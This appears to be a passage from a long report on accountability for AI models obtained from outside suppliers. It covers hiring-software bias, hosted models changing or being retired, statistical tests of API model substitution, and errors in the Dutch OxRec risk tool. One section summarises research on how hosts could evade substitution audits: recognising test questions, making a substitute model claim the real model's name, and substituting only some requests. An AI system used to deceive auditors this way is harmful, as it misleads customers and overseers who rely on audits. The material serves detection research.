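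*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million Hugging Face models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong. But a single blank field is enough to count, and many uploads are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses. In the *Permissive-Washing* count, only 7.7% of models had received even one "like".

It would be more useful to know how well people document the models that others rely on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) at least weights models by downloads, and finds that 7% of downloads are of models that have been through at least two rounds of adaptation. Long chains of adaptation therefore seem to account for a fairly small share of downloads from the site. They may be more common among models that companies adapt privately, which these studies can't measure.

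### Hiring software

In hiring, the information needed to check for bias is often split between companies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports that there are more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources, and that employers often combine several. One vendor's parser may turn each CV into structured data, such as job titles and dates, while another vendor's ranking model scores the applicants. The employer sets the score below which nobody reads an application.

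The vendors hold the training data and the details of how their models work. Employers often get only a high-level summary, and vendors can refuse to give more by calling it a trade secret. But the vendors may have no reliable data on applicants' sex, race or disability, or no legal right to use applicants' data to develop a model. If anyone has this demographic data, it is likely to be the employer or a job platform. Platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that employers need for audits, and are not obliged to share it.

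Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a parser, a ranking model and a threshold can each appear unbiased and still discriminate in combination. They give no figures, but an example with invented ones shows how this could happen. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 equally qualified applicants. The parser makes a mistake on a quarter of the CVs in each group, so its vendor finds no difference in error rates. In group A the mistakes concern hobbies, which the ranking model ignores. People in group B more often have career breaks, and the parser tends to drop the jobs they held before the break.

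The vendor of the ranking model tests it on accurate data and finds that it treats both groups alike. The employer sets a threshold that the best 20% of applicants would pass if the data were right. In group A, 200 people pass. In group B, 250 people have lost part of their work history. If they are typical of their group, 50 of them should have passed but now don't, which leaves 150. The ratio of the two selection rates is

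$$\frac{150/1000}{200/1000} = 0.75$$

Under the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact, and the employer must then show that the selection procedure is necessary for the job. The employer's choice of threshold also contributes to the result, because some of the 50 might have passed with a lower one despite the missing jobs.

The parser's vendor doesn't see who gets an interview. The ranking model's vendor sees the shortened work histories, but not the earlier jobs listed in the original CVs. An employer that knows each applicant's group can measure the difference in outcomes (the 0.75) on its own. It can't tell from this figure whether equally qualified people got different scores or which product is at fault, and it couldn't repair either product.

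The vendors may also have pursued different kinds of fairness without telling the employer. One might hide applicants' sex from its model, while another adjusts its model so that men and women pass at equal rates. If the numbers change from one year to the next, the employer may not know whether the applicants have changed or a vendor has updated its product.

Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong. Somebody who combined the original CVs, the parser's output, the scores and the applicants' groups would have a good chance of finding the missing jobs. But nobody in the chain has to combine them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, makes employers responsible for a yearly bias audit but places no duties on vendors, who can decline to take part. The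 paper is a review of research and regulation, so it can't show how often such harmful combinations occur.

### The case for buying a model

An organisation that builds its own model to avoid these problems may end up with a worse one. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and other companies with limited resources. One interviewee's pet care start-up retrained its model whenever it had collected more videos of dogs, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. Large technology companies commonly deal with this by training a model several times on the same data and keeping the best result. The start-up couldn't afford to, and only one company in the study did it.

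Two language-learning start-ups found that their users expected translations at least as good as Google's, which their own models couldn't match. They considered paying for Google's service but couldn't afford it. The head of analytics at a small property company called Amazon's tools "good products", even though they involved "a lot of black box work". These interviews are more than five years old, but a company that couldn't train a competitive translation model then probably couldn't train a large language model now.

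Cen and colleagues argue that, in general, specialisation lets organisations develop better practices for their part of the work. A supplier with hundreds of customers can also spread the cost of testing and documentation among them, and may hear about a fault from one customer before it affects the others. A power station that built its own detector might have only one engineer on the project and a few hundred pictures. That engineer would know why the detector worked as it did, but could leave. DUO, for example, built its own profile and still lost the reasons for it. Anyone deciding whether to buy a model should therefore compare the records a supplier is willing to share with those their own organisation would realistically keep.

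This argument describes what good suppliers can do, and not all suppliers do it. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that vendors of hiring software rarely have independent evidence for their claims about reducing bias. Even a supplier that tests thoroughly may have tested on people quite unlike those the deployer deals with.

Developers lack information too, because they rarely see how others use their models. A hiring software vendor can't learn whether its tool rejects good applicants unless employers report back, and employers may be reluctant to share information about applicants or to admit that something went wrong. A power station would likewise have security reasons not to share its camera footage with a developer.

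Some of the engineers in Widder and Nafus's study wanted to know more about how their software was used. One had worked closely with a customer on an AI system at the customer's site, but had no way to find out what happened to it after the first prototype. Another wanted to be told when his software was in use, where and for what purpose. A third company offered the same software as a free download or through an email sign-up, and the engineer there preferred the sign-up because it showed him who the customers were. An address list is a modest remedy, but it would let a developer who finds a flaw warn users and ask them what has gone wrong on their side.

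## When a provider changes or withdraws a model that others depend on

Many organisations never receive a copy of the model they use. They send requests over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), to a model on the provider's computers and get the output back. The provider is often the developer, so they can still ask the developer about the model. But the provider also decides which model handles their requests, and for how long.

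A provider may change a model after an audit, so that the results describe a system that is no longer running. It may also withdraw the model, after which outsiders usually can't test it again. Suppose an insurer used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, to assess claims. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired that model on 30 November 2026. If a customer complains in December about a decision made in August, the insurer may have a record of the model's input and output, but it can't easily check whether the model would have treated a similar customer differently.

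### What can change behind the same name

A hosted model's output depends on more than its weights. The provider may add its own system instructions, and filters may block some requests and answers. A router directs each request, sometimes choosing between several models, and sampling code picks each word using the probabilities the model assigns. The provider can also quantise the weights, which means storing each number less precisely. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly alters what it writes. A provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

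Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. But its *Model IDs and versioning* warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and gives this as the most likely explanation if a stable model starts to behave differently. It calls the resulting differences minor.

A provider can change a model's behaviour enough to affect an audit without changing its weights. On 25 September 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. It had released both models only three days earlier, so the fix probably affected few audits, but any image tests from those three days were out of date.

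### What a version name guarantees

Providers offer fixed version names so that customers can avoid some of these changes. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 always referred to the snapshot, or saved version, of the model dated 29 September 2025. The shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent snapshot, so Anthropic could change which model it referred to. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic's names have been fixed even though they contain no date, so a missing date no longer shows that a name can be moved to a different model.

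Other model names are meant to point to newer models over time. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" four times between late June and late November 2026. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it points a "latest" name at a new model, and describes its stable models as ones that "usually don't change". *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, asked for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change after researchers had published results about it.

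An auditor should record the exact version name, and a deployer that wants the audit to stay relevant should use a fixed version. The provider can still change the filters, the router and the sampling code. The deployer also has to trust the provider's claim that the weights are the same, and the version name stops working when the provider retires the model.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known measurement of such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One task was to think step by step and then say whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

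Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable. Critics replied that the study partly measured changes in the format of the answers, and its figures partly support them. In June, GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, and it was right about half the time because about half of them were. Its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4, because it no longer wrote out its working. When the researchers didn't ask for working, even the March version scored only 59.6%. GPT-4 had probably never been good at recognising primes without working, so its score fell when it stopped writing the steps out. In the coding test, an answer counted only if it ran exactly as delivered, and both models made more formatting mistakes in June.

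A change of format can still do damage. If a bank's software is built to run plain code, it may fail when the code arrives with formatting marks around it, even though the code is right. A customer who had chosen the March snapshot by name could have avoided the June changes for as long as OpenAI kept that snapshot available.

Other measurements from the same period found smaller changes. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly, and Chen and colleagues say the shifts it reported on common benchmarks were mostly below 5%. All these models are now old, so the figures don't show how much current models change.

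### Testing which model an interface serves

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI openly offered. It is harder to find out whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve. This question often arises when the host is not the developer. For example, Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and many cloud companies sell access to them. A host can save money by running a compressed copy, and its customers see only the text it returns.

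Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test for this. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could carry it out as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the API and ten from the trusted copy, using the same settings. One answer isn't enough, because language models choose their words partly at random.
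3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
4. Compare the average count for pairs from the same source with the average for pairs from different sources.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sources at random and recalculate, perhaps 1,000 times, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the API's output differs from the copy's.

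The measure in step 4 is

$$D = W_{\text{copy}} + W_{\text{API}} - 2B$$

where each $W$ is the average number of matches within one source and $B$ is the average between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average and answers from different sources at only 9. Then $D = 12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, $B$ would also be about 12, and $D$ would be close to zero.

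In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against changes such as compression and watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in the text). It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision, from 32 bits to 16. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 Llama interfaces run by nine companies, and 11 of the interfaces failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed optimisations that would alter the output.

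A failed test doesn't show why the output differs. The host may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake with the settings. Some differences were large. One interface from the search company Perplexity differed from the Llama model the company claimed to serve about as much as that model differed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose interfaces all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider knew of the results before publication.

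*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined several ways a host could avoid detection. The host can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, add a hidden instruction that makes a substitute give the real model's name, or use the substitute for only some requests, which makes the statistical difference smaller. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals by their text, but these were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. They found that the test from Gao and colleagues usually detected compression in smaller models only about 5% of the time, roughly its rate of false alarms. This is much worse than in the original simulations, so the test may be quite sensitive to how an auditor sets it up.

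Honest hosts also differ from one another, for example in their default system instructions or their temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish these differences from those caused by a host sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Legitimate settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual for the named model at any temperature. The evaluation used 143,955 responses from real interfaces. Competing tests that allowed for the same legitimate settings had no power to detect a substitute answering 10% of 200 requests.

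The most worrying results come from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to provide models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the official service is unavailable. The researchers found that 187 academic papers had used these services. They tested 24 interfaces from three of the services by fingerprinting, which means sending carefully chosen prompts and comparing the answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API but about 37% through the resellers. Failing a fingerprint test is evidence of substitution but not proof, and an interface that passes could still use a different model for the next request. The three services also may not be typical of the other 14.

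These tests also need a reference to compare the API's answers with. Anyone can download a Llama model and use it as the reference, but for closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 the only reference is the official service. A deployer could save a batch of answers during an audit and compare them with new ones later, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but it has to save them before the model changes.

Some providers have removed features that would help users check which model they are getting. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token, allow stronger checks than text alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't supply them or let customers set the temperature, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API in October 2026. Secure hardware that can prove which model it is running would be a better solution, but only the host can install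 it.

### How providers retire models

Providers at least announce retirements, though sometimes not long in advance. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and gave 61 for Sonnet 4.5, about 14 months after the date in the model's name. In 2025 it gave roughly six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but the retirements it announced in 2026 were all about two months away.

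OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, except where there are safety or compliance concerns. It warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-5 got six months' notice and is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three months, ending on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list of retirements. When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

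On its cloud platform, Google blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it. During that month, an auditor with a new account could be unable to query a model that a deployer is still using. Retirement dates can also differ between platforms. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock sets its own dates for Claude models, so an auditor who has missed the date on one platform may still find the model on another.

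Providers have understandable reasons for changing and withdrawing models. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* cites reliability, simpler choices for customers and declining use. Both describe the newer models as safer. A rule against any change after an audit would also stop providers from fixing faults like the one in GPT-6 Sol. But the deployer has to pay for a move it didn't ask for, and the audit of the old model provides little evidence about the replacement.

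Customers can sometimes delay a model's withdrawal. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for the time being.

### What preserved weights would allow

A retired model can be tested again only if somebody has kept its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write and preserve a report on each model's deployment, including an interview with the model, but did not promise to publish the report. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps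 went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

With the weights, an investigator could rerun the insurer's August claim, changing only the customer's age or address, to see whether the decision changes. Someone with direct access could also examine the model's internal workings, or check whether the replacement has the same fault. Because the output is partly random, the investigator would have to repeat each request many times to estimate how likely the disputed answer was, rather than recreate it exactly. The insurer would need to have kept its instructions and the claim. Anthropic would need to have kept the filters, sampling code and settings from August, which its commitment doesn't mention.

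The commitment doesn't give outsiders a right to use the preserved models. Anthropic has so far made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still use the model, and that others can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. These users can only send the model requests; they can't inspect its weights. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running.

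The promise to keep the weights also lasts only as long as the company, so if the company closes, deployers might have nobody to ask for them. A deployer that uses a model with public weights can keep its own copy, but it then has to run the model and deal with its faults itself.

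## A case in detail: the OxRec risk tool in Dutch probation

The three Dutch probation organisations ran OxRec incorrectly for about seven years without noticing. This happened even though they had their own copy, which no provider could change or withdraw. They also knew who had developed the model, and anyone could read its formula in a scientific journal.

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to offend again. A probation worker enters 13 characteristics, such as age, previous violence, income and drug misuse. The tool returns the probability of any new offence and of a violent one, and labels each risk low, medium or high. These results go into the advice that prosecutors and judges receive, for example on whether someone should have treatment as a condition of a sentence. In 2023 and 2024 the probation service used the tool about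 43,500 times a year.

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security investigated OxRec in 2025 and published its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), on 12 February 2026.

### From Swedish prisons to Dutch probation

Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec in 2016 from data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a statistical method that estimates from past cases how much each characteristic raises or lowers the rate of reoffending. The Dutch probation service wanted to use the tool on a different population, including people who had never been in prison and suspects who had not been convicted. Before adopting it in 2018, the service asked the developers to test it on Dutch records.

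The developers describe that test in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019). They checked which of 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation from 2011 and 2012 reoffended within two years. The Swedish version predicted far too much reoffending. In the Netherlands, 44% of released prisoners and 28% of people on probation committed a new offence of any kind, compared with 59% of released prisoners in Sweden.

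The developers therefore recalibrated the model, which means that they adjusted its outputs to the new population without relearning how much each input counts relative to the others. Their Dutch formula for the probability of any new offence within two years is

$$P = 1 - S^{\exp(c\,(x - 0.0392))}$$

where $x$ is the sum of the person's Swedish weights. The constants $S$ and $c$ come from the Dutch data, and there are two sets of them. For released prisoners, $S = 0.4450$ and $c = 0.8604$. For people who had not been detained, $S = 0.5612$ and $c = 0.7741$, which gives lower risks. The 0.0392 makes up for an input that the Dutch version doesn't use. The weights work on a logarithmic scale, so a weight of 0.571 for drug misuse does not add 57 percentage points to anyone's risk.

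### Three mistakes in the software

The probation service built this formula into its own software, where the inspectors found three mistakes:

1. The software used the prisoners' formula for people who had not been detained, and the other formula for prisoners.
2. It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
3. For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, so the risk for people who misused drugs came out too low.

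The second mistake happened to cancel out the first. Someone who had spent three months in prison counted as not detained, and so got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one.

To see what the swap did, take a person on probation whose weights add up to −0.7. The correct formula gives

$$1 - 0.5612^{\exp(0.7741 \times (-0.7392))} \approx 0.28$$

This is a realistic case, since 28% is also the share of the probation sample that reoffended. The software used the prisoners' constants instead:

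$$1 - 0.4450^{\exp(0.8604 \times (-0.7392))} \approx 0.35$$

The medium category starts at 30%, so a person who should have been rated low came out as medium. For someone with the same total who had spent a year in prison, the software would have given 28% instead of the correct 35%. The wrong drug weight has a smaller effect, and in this example it would lower the result by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

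### What the Dutch version left out

The Dutch version had other problems before anyone programmed it. The original model used two inputs that the Dutch version lacked, migration background and severe mental illness.

The probation service dropped migration background because using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity, which the Dutch constitution forbids. The developers then gave everyone 30.75% of that input's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. The weight for general reoffending was −0.1275, so the Swedish model gave people with a migration background a slightly lower risk than otherwise similar people. With the input restored, the person in the example would have a risk of about 26% with a migration background and between 28% and 29% without one. The Dutch version gives 28% either way. Leaving the input out removed a direct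 distinction by origin but slightly raised the estimates for people with a migration background. It is unknown whether the Swedish weight would have been right for the Netherlands.

The Dutch records had no data on severe mental illness, so the developers set it to "no" for everyone, reasoning that it was rare (only 3% of the Swedish cohort had it). *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* accepts this as a normal way to test a model on a whole population, but not as a way to assess individuals. A probation worker who knows that a client has psychoses has nowhere to enter it, so the estimate for that client will be too low.

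The definitions of 11 of the 13 remaining inputs also changed. Having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month in Sweden, but in the Netherlands it also includes volunteering and looking after one's children. The Swedish model used a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, which the developers replaced with a Dutch questionnaire item about "drinking a lot". They published a list of these differences and recommended more precise definitions when the tool went into use.

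According to the inspectors, the right way to remove an input is to retrain the model, because the weights depend on one another and removing one should change all the others. The service could have had this done during the Dutch test, or later with the data it had collected since 2018. Fazel and colleagues had considered re-estimating the weights but decided against it, because they were testing an existing tool and recalibration had already brought the predicted totals into line with the actual ones. Their argument is reasonable for totals but weaker for an individual, because the average can be right while the estimates for people with psychoses are all too low.

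### How many scores were wrong

The inspectors simulated the tool with and without its defects, including the two missing inputs, and compared the resulting risk categories:

| Risk category | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

"Correct" here means the category that the full model would have given, whether or not the person went on to reoffend. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", but even an OxRec implemented without errors would often be wrong about who would reoffend. In the developers' test, 40% of the released prisoners it rated as high risk for any new offence did not reoffend within two years.

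The inspectors calculated the percentages from every possible combination of inputs, about 2.9 million, and counted each combination once. A combination that fits thousands of clients had the same influence on the result as one that fits nobody, so the percentages also don't describe real people.

This affects one of the report's main messages, that the tool mostly underestimated risk. The swap lowered the estimates only for people who had been detained for six months or more. The developers' Dutch sample included 1,962 of them, compared with 6,329 people on probation, whose estimates the swap would have raised. The mix of clients has probably changed since 2012, and the service also uses the tool on suspects. The other defects mostly lowered estimates, though by less than the swap changed them. Even so, it is quite possible that the tool overestimated real clients' risk more often than it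 underestimated it. The inspectors did not investigate which people were put in the wrong category.

The tool also ranked people less accurately in the Netherlands than in Sweden. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The inspectors cite 0.75 for Sweden and 0.68 for the Netherlands. The developers point out that some better-known tools have done worse outside research studies, at 0.60 and 0.55. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.71 for OxRec.

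The Dutch AUC of 0.68 is for the published formula, and nobody seems to have measured the software that probation workers used. Measuring the software's AUC might not have helped much, because AUC depends only on the order in which people are ranked. Both formulas rise with $x$, so using the wrong one for a whole group changes everyone's percentage but leaves their order the same. As with the kidney models at the American veterans' hospitals, somebody had to compare the predicted risks with what happened.

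### How the inspectors found the mistakes

The inspectors compared the published papers with the program's source code and its functional design, the document that sets out what the software should do. The version history showed that the mistakes had been there since the tool went live in 2018. Nobody had used the probation service's records to check this before the inspection, although they were much better than those of DUO, which could not retrieve some of the analyses behind its profile.

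One calculation by hand would have exposed the swap. The service had too few software tests to catch it, and no person or committee was in charge of the algorithms. The limited knowledge of them was spread across three organisations, which advised on the tools case by case and left the decisions to their directors. The service had no plan for regular validation, although from 2020 it could have checked the first two-year predictions against actual reoffending.

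Probation workers had little chance of noticing. They saw the percentage but not the weights behind it, and 35% looks as plausible as 28%. They also often never learn whether a client reoffends. One clue was in the developers' paper, which mentions that very few people on probation had a predicted risk above 50%. If the software rated many more of them as high risk, someone who knew the paper might have become suspicious.

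Outsiders could read the formula but not the program. Clients, prosecutors and judges received the percentages, and the inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate. A defence lawyer with the client's 13 answers could in principle have redone the calculation, but would have needed a reason to doubt it.

### What part the developers had in it

The developers carried out the Dutch test, chose the 30.75%, set severe mental illness to "no" and published the recalibrated formulas. The inspectors attribute the software to the probation service. Neither the inspectors nor Fazel and colleagues say that anyone from Oxford wrote the program, supplied test cases for it or checked it. The inspectors interviewed the service's IT staff and several outside experts, but their list of interviews includes nobody from Oxford, so the developers' account of the hand-over is missing.

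The developers were still involved with the tool, however. Seena Fazel, who led the Dutch test, co-wrote the probation service's reply to a critic in 2020, when the software had been using the wrong formulas for about two years. Fazel was also one of the researchers who tested the tool in England in 2023. In the 2019 paper, the developers wrote that a further Dutch validation, with definitions closer to the original ones, was "currently ongoing", but the inspectors mention no result from it.

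This is a milder form of the developer-user disconnect than Barclay and colleagues predicted. The service could have asked the developers almost anything, but it had no reason to ask about a mistake it didn't know it had made. The developers could not have found the swap without seeing the program or a few of its results.

### The warning about neighbourhoods and income

The critic was Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht University. The university's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* summarises his argument that the tool creates or reinforces the possibility of unequal treatment by race or social class. One of OxRec's inputs is a deprivation score for the person's neighbourhood. Because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, the score can partly stand in for ethnicity even though ethnicity is not an input.

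The service replied that the Dutch version doesn't ask about ethnicity, and the minister at the time said that the score reflects socio-economic status. Neither explained why the score could not reflect ethnicity as well. DUO and its ministry had reasoned in much the same way about distance and education.

The service also argued that the neighbourhood score hardly mattered, because it changed the estimates by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectors saw this small effect as a reason against using the score. Under the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an input that is probably a proxy for race or nationality is acceptable only under strict conditions, including that it substantially improves the predictions, and an input with a minimal effect is unlikely to do that. The inspectors made the same objection to income, whose effect nobody had measured, and concluded that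 the tool's current use was unlawful.

The government has not gone that far. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of written answers to parliament, the junior justice minister says that the probation service is investigating and will remove inputs only if they lead to unjustified distinctions. Jessica Westerik, the service's director, told Dutch television that it had taken the 2020 warning "very seriously", but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. The inspectors found no steps after 2020 to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. Evidence that an input predicts reoffending doesn't establish whether using it is fair, so the service would have needed to examine fairness separately.

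### How much the score influenced the advice

The service's main defence is that OxRec never decided anything. Probation workers first investigate a person's circumstances, such as housing, work and relationships, then use the tool as a "mirror" for their own judgement. In the government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the junior minister adds that nobody can establish whether the mistakes changed any advice, because human judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards. Westerik could not rule out that some people had been released too early or received longer sentences, but thought the likelihood "very low".

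There are good reasons to use a tool like OxRec. Unaided judgement varies from one worker to another and can be prejudiced, and the service cites research in which professionals did better with a tool than on experience alone. Workers could disagree with OxRec if they gave reasons.

But the training material encouraged them to trust it. A training podcast told workers that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. For a client whom the worker rated medium risk and the tool rated low, it suggested checking whether the tool's percentage was only a point or two below the medium category before adjusting one's judgement. The swap could move a percentage by seven points. The software also showed the tool's result just before the worker entered a final judgement.

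In 2023 and 2024 the workers' judgement matched the tool's category in 78% of cases. This may only mean that both were based on the same facts. A study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which the inspectors cite, found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on the final judgement, but that the score was not decisive. For violent reoffending, the score had more influence than any other factor. Some of the five workers the inspectors interviewed said that the score could settle their judgement when they were in doubt. Wrong scores therefore probably changed some advice, most likely in borderline cases, but how often is unknown.

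Coenradie and Van Bruggen write that the government knows of no case in which someone demonstrably got a heavier sentence because of the algorithm. That is not very reassuring if nobody can reconstruct the advice. But if the service still has the 13 answers for each client, as the inspectors' suggestion about retraining implies, it could run them through the corrected formula and count how many people were put in a category that was too high or too low. This would not show what happened in court, but the count would be based on real clients instead of the 2.9 million imaginary ones.

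### Three tools for sexual offences

The inspectors also examined three North American tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. STATIC-99R covers fixed facts such as earlier convictions, STABLE-2007 covers things that can change slowly, such as impulsiveness, and ACUTE-2007 covers immediate circumstances, such as access to potential victims. The worker gives a whole number of points for each question, and the total determines the risk category.

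The inspectors found no mistakes in how the software calculates these scores. That may be partly because there is less to get wrong, and workers can see the points for every question and add them up themselves. Workers also get about six months of training for this work, and the manuals run to more than 560 pages.

The evidence that the tools work in the Netherlands is weaker than the evidence for OxRec. A Dutch study of STATIC-99R found an AUC of 0.74, but it used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not check whether the risk levels were right. The inspectors found no Dutch validation of the other two. Workers who use several of the tools together have to calculate a combined category themselves by following the manuals, because the software doesn't do it.

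The labels don't match either. On STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6% risk of reoffending, while on OxRec it starts at 30% for violence and 50% for any offence. Workers see no percentage for STATIC-99R, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same risk on both tools. Workers' final judgement agreed with these tools in 82.1% of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec.

### Whether OxRec counts as AI

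The probation service told the inspectors that OxRec is not an AI system because it doesn't keep learning. The service had therefore done nothing to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The inspectors disagreed. The Act's definition says that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so a fixed model can qualify. The more important criterion is that the system infers how to get from inputs to outputs, and OxRec meets it because an algorithm learned its weights from labelled examples. By the same reasoning, the three tools for sexual offences are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. The Act would then not cover them, even though the Dutch evidence for them is weaker than for OxRec.

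The inspectors note that OxRec at first sight resembles something the Act bans, which is predicting crime purely by profiling people. They think the ban does not apply because a probation worker makes the final assessment on wider grounds. That leaves OxRec in the "high-risk" category, for which most duties apply from August 2030 by their reckoning. The classification therefore depends on the worker's independence, which the same inspectors had doubts about. The government has left the question open and says the probation service is examining whether the Act applies.

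### The repair and the pause

The inspectors warned the service's directors in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the junior minister says that an earlier pause would have been irresponsible because the service first had to make new working arrangements. Workers now assess the risk without OxRec and have a colleague check their judgement. The three tools for sexual offences remain in use.

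The service wants to bring OxRec back once it has checked the whole program and made the other improvements. The tool's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, listed it as "in development" on 16 February 2026 and noted that the Dutch validation was being repeated. The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. By early December there seems to have been no public announcement that the tool was back in use.

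## What documents can carry in place of people

The inspectors found OxRec's swapped formulas by comparing the program with papers its developers had published years earlier, so they did not have to rely on the memory of anyone at Oxford. Documents can therefore partly replace absent developers, but only if somebody wrote down what a later reader needs.

Suppose a bank buys a loan model in 2026, the vendor later closes, and an auditor in 2036 has to decide whether the bank may keep using the model. The auditor has only the documents that came with it, and their contents depend largely on which of several standard formats the vendor followed.

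### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is named after the datasheets that come with electronic components. The people who made a dataset answer open questions about it, in a format that discourages terse answers. The auditor could learn where the loan records came from, how the vendor had cleaned them and what it thought they were suitable for. One section covers maintenance, including how users will hear that the dataset has become obsolete. Barclay and colleagues, who reviewed the main formats in 2020, note that Gebru's team chose not to automate the process, because writing the answers by hand gives researchers a chance to reconsider what they are doing.

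Bender and Friedman's data statement, a related format for language data, distinguishes the people who labelled the data from those who decided what to include. The same distinction would be useful for a loan model, because an auditor who doubts its definition of "creditworthy" needs to know who chose it.

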